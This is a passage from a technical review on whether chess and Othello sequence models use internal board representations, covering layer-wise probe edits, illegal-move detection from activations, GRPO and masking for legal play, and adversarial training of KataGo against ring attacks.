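The figures for the models without joint training are harder to interpret. Between 14% and 39% of their illegal moves are legal on the board the probe decodes, which may be far more than chance would produce. If the probe misplaces one bishop, perhaps ten extra moves look legal, out of roughly 4,000 pairs of squares. But the model's errors are not random pairs, so a fair baseline would check the same illegal moves against other boards with equally many mistakes. Balogh and Jelasity give no such baseline.

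They also compared the moves to which a model gives a probability of at least 0.01 with the moves that are legal on the probe's board. They divided the number of moves in both sets by the number in at least one. Agreement was low for next-token models with joint probes, but a model can also score low on this measure because it favours a few good moves. If 30 moves are legal and the model gives at least 0.01 to six of them and to no illegal move, the score is 6/30, or 0.2.

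### Gradients at right angles

The last piece of evidence comes from comparing two gradients with respect to x, the activation vector in the last layer. Both the probe and the part of the network that outputs the next token (the two "heads") take x as input. The gradient of each head's loss is the direction in which changing x would increase that loss fastest. If the two heads relied on the same information, one might expect these directions to overlap.

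Balogh and Jelasity measured the overlap by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Averaged over 10,000 games, the distance ranged from 0.966 to 1.000 across the 24 models. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the two heads rely on independent parts of the representation.

In a space of 768 dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. Cao and colleagues note that the cosine between random directions in 512 dimensions is typically about 0.035 in absolute value, and the same calculation for 768 dimensions gives about 0.03. A cosine near zero is therefore what one would expect from unrelated directions, but many related computations would give one too. The Lichess model's average cosine of 0.034 may even reflect a slight real overlap, since positive and negative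 values from unrelated directions should cancel over thousands of games.

Joint probes pose a further difficulty because a probe that is almost always right has a loss close to zero and therefore a tiny gradient. Cosine distance ignores the gradient's length, so the comparison depends on the direction of whatever small errors remain.

The more serious objection is that the last layer is the wrong place to look. There, the score of token k is simply u_k · x, where u_k is a fixed list of weights for that token. Adding a board direction v to x changes the score by

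α(u_k · v),

and nothing else happens, because no layers remain to work out what the new board would allow. Imagine a network that finds the check from h5 in layer 6, settles on g7g6 by layer 10, and still carries a record of the queen in layer 12. Erasing the queen in layer 12 would leave the reply unchanged, even though the queen was the reason for it.

### The layer decides whether an edit works

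The choice of layer matters in Karvonen's smaller chess model, which has eight layers. He removed a piece in one layer at a time and measured the share of moves that were legal on the edited board. Without any edit, 41.0% of moves were legal on that board.

| Layer edited | Legal moves on the edited board | Change from no edit, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
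| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

Editing only the fifth layer works almost as well as editing several layers together, which gave 90.4%. Editing the last layer has almost no effect, so someone who had tested only that layer would have concluded that the model doesn't use the board.

Othello networks behave in the same way. Hazineh and colleagues found that single-layer edits mostly worked in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, even though the probe was near its most accurate in those last two. Li and colleagues explain that an edit confined to the deepest layers leaves the network too little computation to adapt. Chawla and colleagues similarly note that a change in the final layer of their own networks can only relabel the output.

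Hazineh and colleagues also report that a one-layer network plays legal Othello moves about 95% of the time and contains a representation of the board that can be decoded but that the network does not use. But the network's only layer is also its last, so their edit to that representation may have failed because no later layer could use the change.

Balogh and Jelasity probe only the last layer. Their evidence supports the claim that the board in the last layer has little influence on the next token, which is narrower than the claim they make. It would also be true of a network that chose every move from an internal board a few layers earlier. Their models might still differ from the edited ones, since theirs are larger and some learned from random chess games, but their measurements cannot show that they do.

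### An experiment that would decide

The models are public, so a tester could repeat Karvonen's edits on them. This would require new probes for every layer, preferably with labels relative to the side to move. The tester would then take ordinary positions and add or remove a piece in the model's internal representation of the board, from the middle layers to the last. Because these models produce a move as two tokens, the edit would have to apply both when the model predicts the starting square and when it predicts the destination.

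*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes editing an Othello model's internal representation of the board in every layer, then comparing the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Editing several layers tends to work better than editing one, but the reason is unclear. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may still use unedited information or may undo the edit. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) takes the improvement as a sign that each layer holds its own version of the board.

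The edits would need controls like those in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), which studied a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers ran the model on one board and replaced its activations with those from a paired board that had a different best move. When they did this at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the paired board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement. Activations from an unrelated board led to that move in only 12 cases, so disruption alone cannot explain the result.

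The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect, which looks like the reverse of Karvonen's finding. But replacing the whole vector also carries over any move the network has already chosen, so a replacement that works in a late layer may be transferring that move rather than the board. A test of the board's role has to change only the part of the activations that encodes the board.

If the edits worked, the claim that the board has no causal role would be wrong for those models, but it would still be unclear why they fail under attack. To find out, a tester could take positions where an adversary has provoked an illegal move, read the board from the middle layers, and correct any mistakes in it. If the model's move then became legal, the wrong board would have caused the failure. If the board was already right, or correcting it made no difference, the problem would be in how the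 network gets from a position to a move.

### Many narrow rules instead of one

A network can have and use an internal board but still compute it unreliably. In 2024, researchers who traced the computations of Li and colleagues' Othello network concluded that it probably has no single procedure for updating the board. It seems to combine many rules, or heuristics, each of which covers a small part of the board and is usually right.

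One neuron activates when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It then shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "belongs to the player who just moved". This is correct if the new disc has trapped a line of discs there. But the neuron responds to occupied squares regardless of who owns the discs, so it sometimes makes the wrong change, which later layers have to undo. It also does nothing when the same pattern appears elsewhere on the board.

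The design of a transformer makes such shortcuts plausible. A person would update the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network would need about 60 layers to do this for a whole game of Othello. Their network has eight, so it has to compute the current position from the entire move list in a few steps.

The network appears to use both its representation of the board and simpler cues to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the board filled up. Simpler cues may be enough late in the game, when an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Editing the board representation in those positions still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

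This account would naturally explain rare failures. Thousands of overlapping rules would correct each other's mistakes in nearly every position, giving an error rate like the 0.01% on held-out games. In a few positions, several rules would be wrong at once, and an adversary could search for those positions. Balogh and Jelasity cite the 2024 work as evidence that the network's world model is fragmented. But nobody has traced a particular illegal move to the failure of specific rules, and the detailed evidence comes from Othello, not from the attacked chess models.

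### Detecting illegal moves from activations

Cao and colleagues asked whether the Othello network's activations also register that a move breaks the rules. They divide illegal moves into three classes:

- a disc on an occupied square;
- a disc on an empty square that traps nothing;
- a move that would be legal for the other player.

The first measurement was the probability the network gives to illegal moves when it plays both sides. The curve reaches 7.1% at move 58. The paper's main text presents this as the probability of an illegal move at that point, but the appendix defines it as the probability of at least one illegal move up to then, 1 − ∏(1 − pₜ). The average for a single move is therefore about 0.13%. The 7.1% figure is lower than the 11.5% of games that contained an illegal move, probably because games drop out of the average after their first violation, which leaves games where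 illegal moves were less likely.

The training data for the legality probes paired each move from random legal games with an illegal move in the same position. A linear probe on the sixth layer correctly classified 89.0% of moves as legal or illegal. A second probe, which also classified the type of violation, was right 77.6% of the time. It was least accurate on moves to occupied squares, although the rule against them is the simplest of the three.

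The legal-or-illegal probe had an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal move. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold for calling a move illegal. Suppose two illegal moves score 3 and 1, and two legal moves score 2 and 0. The illegal move has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

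Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations z travel from one move to the next:

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖.

The detector compares each distance with the average for that stage of legal games and treats a shorter step than usual as suspicious. A move scores high when its step and the next three are more suspicious than the four before it. The detector's AUROC is about 0.68 overall, 0.76 for moves that trap nothing and 0.60 for moves onto occupied squares.

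The result improved to about 0.75 when the researchers first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents them using a small number of active features from a large dictionary. They tried eight types of autoencoder and ranked them on the same 500 games, so the best score may be slightly too high.

An AUROC of 0.68 is too low for a practical alarm. At the threshold that Cao and colleagues chose for the version without an autoencoder, the detector catches 66% of violations and wrongly flags 32% of legal moves. If 13 moves in 10,000 were illegal, the detector would catch about nine of them and raise more than 3,000 false alarms.

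The researchers also did not test the detectors on the network's own mistakes. They inserted illegal moves chosen at random, and the network would have given most of these a very low probability. The network rated its own illegal moves highly, so its activations may look normal after them. The 115 games in which the network broke the rules on its own would provide a direct test.

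## Attempts to make rule-following more robust

Balogh and Jelasity's adversaries defeated every model, including those trained on larger datasets, with the legal-distribution objective, or with a joint board-state probe. Other researchers have tried to reduce illegal moves by rewarding legal ones or by checking each move before the model plays it, but they tested these methods only on ordinary games and puzzles. Another approach is to train a model on the games in which an attacker beat it. The best evidence on this approach comes from Go, where the attacks caused losses rather than illegal moves.

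### Rewarding legal moves

*Mixture of Masters* further trained ten copies of Karvonen's chess model, each on the games of one grandmaster. This narrower training made illegal moves more common. Only about 78% to 87% of the copies' games against the engine Stockfish had no illegal moves, and an illegal move lost the game at once.

The researchers then trained each copy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In each position, the model samples several moves from its own probabilities, and a program gives each one a reward. Training makes the moves with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. As *VAM* (2026) explains, comparing moves within a group removes the need for a second network that estimates how well the model is doing.

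A candidate that is not a well-formed move gets a reward of −1, and a legal move gets 1. An illegal but well-formed move gets 0.5 − d, where d is between 0 and 1 and measures how far its spelling is from that of the closest legal move. Each candidate's reward r then becomes an advantage,

A = (r − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The size of A determines how strongly training raises or lowers the candidate's probability, within limits that keep each update small.

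One example is the earlier position in which the white queen gives check from h5 and g6 is the only legal reply. In this example, the model draws eight candidates, as in the study, and d is the number of changed characters divided by the length of the longer move.

| Candidate | Times drawn | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| g6 | 5 | 1 | 0.77 |
| g5 | 1 | 0 | −1.08 |
| Nc6 | 2 | −0.17 | −1.39 |

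The moves g5 and Nc6 both leave the king in check, but g5 gets a higher reward because partial credit depends on spelling and g5 is spelled more like g6. If all eight candidates had been legal, their rewards would have been equal and the model would have learned nothing from the position. A model learns about legality from GRPO only in positions where it sometimes makes illegal moves, and such positions are rare in ordinary games once a model plays well.

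Over 6,000 training steps, the average reward rose for all ten copies, from between −0.60 and −0.28 to between 0.01 and 0.50. *Mixture of Masters* interprets the positive values as a sign that most moves were now legal. But even if every illegal candidate received the minimum reward of −1, an average of 0.01 would mean that only about half the candidates were legal, and an average of 0.50 would mean about three quarters. Higher rewards for the illegal candidates would lower these shares further. The copies probably did better in actual games because they always played their top choice there.

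In games against Stockfish's weakest level, the share of games without an illegal move rose after GRPO for nine of the ten copies, judging by the middle half of the results. *Mixture of Masters* shows this in a chart but gives no percentages for play after GRPO. The win and draw rates suggest a modest gain. For the five copies the researchers selected as the best, losses of all kinds, including those from illegal moves, fell from about 28% of games to 26%. Stockfish played to win, not to provoke illegal moves, so the results are weak evidence of how the copies would fare against an adversary.

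Two studies of language models also found improvements without using an adversary. In *The Weight of Silence*, GRPO raised the share of legal moves from 38% to 52% on 100 fixed chess positions and eliminated all 28 false claims of checkmate. When the model also learned to do some of its reasoning in its activations instead of in text, the share reached 61% and was still rising slightly when training stopped.

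*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* used GRPO to train language models on tic-tac-toe, partly by rewarding legal moves. The best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt showed the board as a text diagram instead of describing it in words. The researchers had not searched for a format that would cause errors, so an adversary might find one that lowers accuracy further.

### Checking moves outside the network

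Masking prevents illegal moves without changing the network. A rules program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest:

M′(a|s) = M(a|s) / Σ M(b|s), summed over all b ∈ W(s), if a is legal, and 0 otherwise.

If a model writes a move as two tokens, the program can apply the mask at each token. In the position with the queen on h5, it would allow only g7 as the starting square and then only g6 as the destination. The program also has to mask the end-of-game marker until the game is over.

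No adversary can make a correctly masked model play an illegal move, but this would also be true if the network were untrained, though its legal moves would be poor. If the network gave the illegal move b8c6 a probability of 0.6 and g7g6 a probability of 0.1, the masked system would still answer the check with g7g6. A tester therefore has to look at the network's probabilities before masking to find out what it has learned.

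*Mixture of Masters* compared masking with GRPO. The table shows the average score of the same five copies as a percentage of the points available, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

| | Without masking | With masking | Gain from masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 64.1 | 77.1 | 13.0 |
| After GRPO | 63.6 | 77.5 | 13.9 |

The last column estimates the points lost to illegal moves. This loss was no smaller after GRPO, which is hard to reconcile with a large fall in illegal moves. The estimate is rough, because each copy's score varied by three to five points between runs, but the gain from masking did not shrink for any of the five copies.

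The model can also propose moves freely while a checker rejects the bad ones. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested this method on 600 positions from 300 checkmate puzzles. The model suggested a move, and a program checked whether it was legal. If it was, Stockfish checked whether it brought checkmate closer. If either check failed, the model received an explanation and tried again, up to ten times.

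Tang compared this loop with a single attempt and with ten attempts without feedback. The table shows the share of positions in which the model produced at least one legal move.

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | Ten attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 5.5% | 51.5% | 81.3% |
| RedPajama 3B | 19.3% | 50.8% | 95.3% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 83.7% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| ChessGPT-Chat | 76.3% | 94.8% | 97.3% |

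RedPajama is a general language model with three billion parameters, and the ChessGPT models are versions of it trained further on chess. With ten attempts per position, RedPajama produced a legal move in 50.8% of positions. The figure would have been about 88% if each attempt had an independent 19.3% chance of success, so the model probably kept failing in the same positions. Feedback helped in most of those positions. The ChessGPT models gained little or nothing from feedback beyond what ten attempts gave them.

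In practice, even the middle column depends on a checker, because something has to pick out a legal move from the ten attempts. The loop also guarantees less than masking does. It can block every illegal move, but RedPajama still failed to produce a legal one within ten attempts in 4.7% of positions. An adversary could look for more such positions. Tang used only ordinary puzzles, so nobody knows how often that search would succeed.

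The feedback did not change RedPajama's weights, so without the checker the model would presumably return to producing legal moves about 19% of the time. Training can achieve similar results without a checker, at least on familiar positions. Tang's own model, KinGPT, has only 25 million parameters, and the version trained on 13 million puzzle positions gave legal moves 98.5% of the time on its first attempt.

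### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the network to try to remove the weaknesses that attacks expose. The developer attacks the model, adds its failures, paired with better replies, to the training data, and trains it further. The original attack may then stop working, but that doesn't show that the model is robust, so the developer has to train or run a new attack against the updated model and repeat the process if that attack succeeds.

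Tseng and colleagues tested this approach and a different network design on the Go program KataGo. Without these defences, the original attack, which captured a ring of KataGo's stones, won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers tried the simplest defence: they began starting a small share of its practice games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from positions containing the rings of stones that the original attacker exploited. KataGo learned to defend well against that attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the December 2023 version of KataGo. It won 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and 27% when it examined 65,536. The developers added positions from the new attacks to the training data, but another new attacker won 75% and 56% of games, respectively, against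 the May 2024 version.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that did not involve a ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

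For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training its attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each attacker, yet the final attacker still beat the final version. The defence also seems to have made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, since the original version won 66% of games against the defended one with equal search.

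The third defence changed the network's architecture, a possible cause of the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that such a network might evaluate large groups of stones badly. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but the ring attack beat this program too.

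The table shows how often new attackers won. The last column gives the computing power used to train each attacker, including any earlier attackers it was built from, as a share of the power used to train the program.

| Program | Wins at 4,096 positions per move | Wins at 65,536 | Attacker's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
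| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | not reported | 78% | 467% |

The defences made attacks harder. One attacker trained from an early starting point won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. The transformer result shows that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. The attacker used more than four times as much computing power as the program, so the result does not show that the transformer can be attacked with little computing power.

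Adversarial training failed mainly because KataGo learned to handle particular rings without learning the general principle. The new attacks changed the size and position of the ring or the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, who can always respond by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring falls. KataGo could also train against only a few kinds of attack, because finding new ones took so much computing power. Over the nine rounds, every attacker used some form of ring, and training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence.

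Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. They suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and propose looking for faster ways to find varied attacks.

### From Go to legal moves

No published study appears to have trained a game-playing sequence model on its own adversarial games. Balogh and Jelasity's training methods do not include this, and the reinforcement-learning studies did not use an adversary to choose their positions.

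Such training is likely to be easier for legality than for Go strategy, because a rules program identifies every illegal move immediately, whereas KataGo's own evaluations could not reveal its mistake in time. The program's list of legal replies can also be used directly as the training target under the legal-distribution objective.

Finding failures also takes much less computing than in Go. Tseng and colleagues' attackers took between about 1,400 and 7,300 days to train on one data-centre chip, including the training of the earlier attackers they were built from. At the speed Balogh and Jelasity measured against their Random-10M model, the Illegal Move Oracle could play 10,000 games in about 80 hours on one chip, and most of those games would end in a violation. Each round would probably take longer as the model improved, but a developer could still run many more rounds than in Go.

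The Go results concern strategy, so they cannot show whether a sequence model would learn the rules this way. Judging whether a ring of stones will survive can require looking many moves ahead, whereas the legality of a move depends only on the current position. But KataGo, unlike a sequence model, receives the board and can search before it moves.

Soundness is also a stricter goal than winning most games. A Go program that lost only 1% of its games against any attacker would be impressively robust, but a chess model that made an illegal move in 1% of attacked games would still be unsound.

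KataGo's defences failed because of narrow learning, which can also affect whether a model plays legal moves. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* describes a small chess model trained first only on games without checks, then on 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks. In other positions with a knight check, the probability it gave to legal moves rose from 0.57 to 0.90. A player cannot block a knight's check, so the examples contained no blocks, and in positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell from 0.39 to 0.35. Training on the same number of ordinary moves caused a similar fall, so the model had learned nothing useful about blocking from the knight checks. Training on blocks raised the probability to 0.89.

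An adversary facing the model trained on knight checks could switch to a different kind of check, such as one from a queen on h5 that Black can only block. To guard against this, a developer would need to train the model on many kinds of failure, and the Illegal Move Oracle might not supply them if it kept finding the same weakness.

Training may at least need few examples of each kind. In the same study, replies to check were added to the training of larger and smaller chess models that had never trained on them. The models reached a set level of skill with less than 1% of the training text that a new model would have needed, or between 3% and 8% counting the steps used to restart training.

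Balogh and Jelasity's released models would allow a direct test. A developer could attack Random-10M, then train one copy of it on the histories that led to illegal moves, mixed with ordinary games so that it did not forget how to play them. More training might reduce errors by itself, so a second copy should receive the same amount of extra training on random games. The developer would then test both copies from new openings, using the Illegal Move Oracle and attacks that had not contributed to the training data, such as a search that looks several moves ahead. If the first copy resisted only the Illegal Move Oracle, its training would have failed to protect it against new attacks, as KataGo's did.
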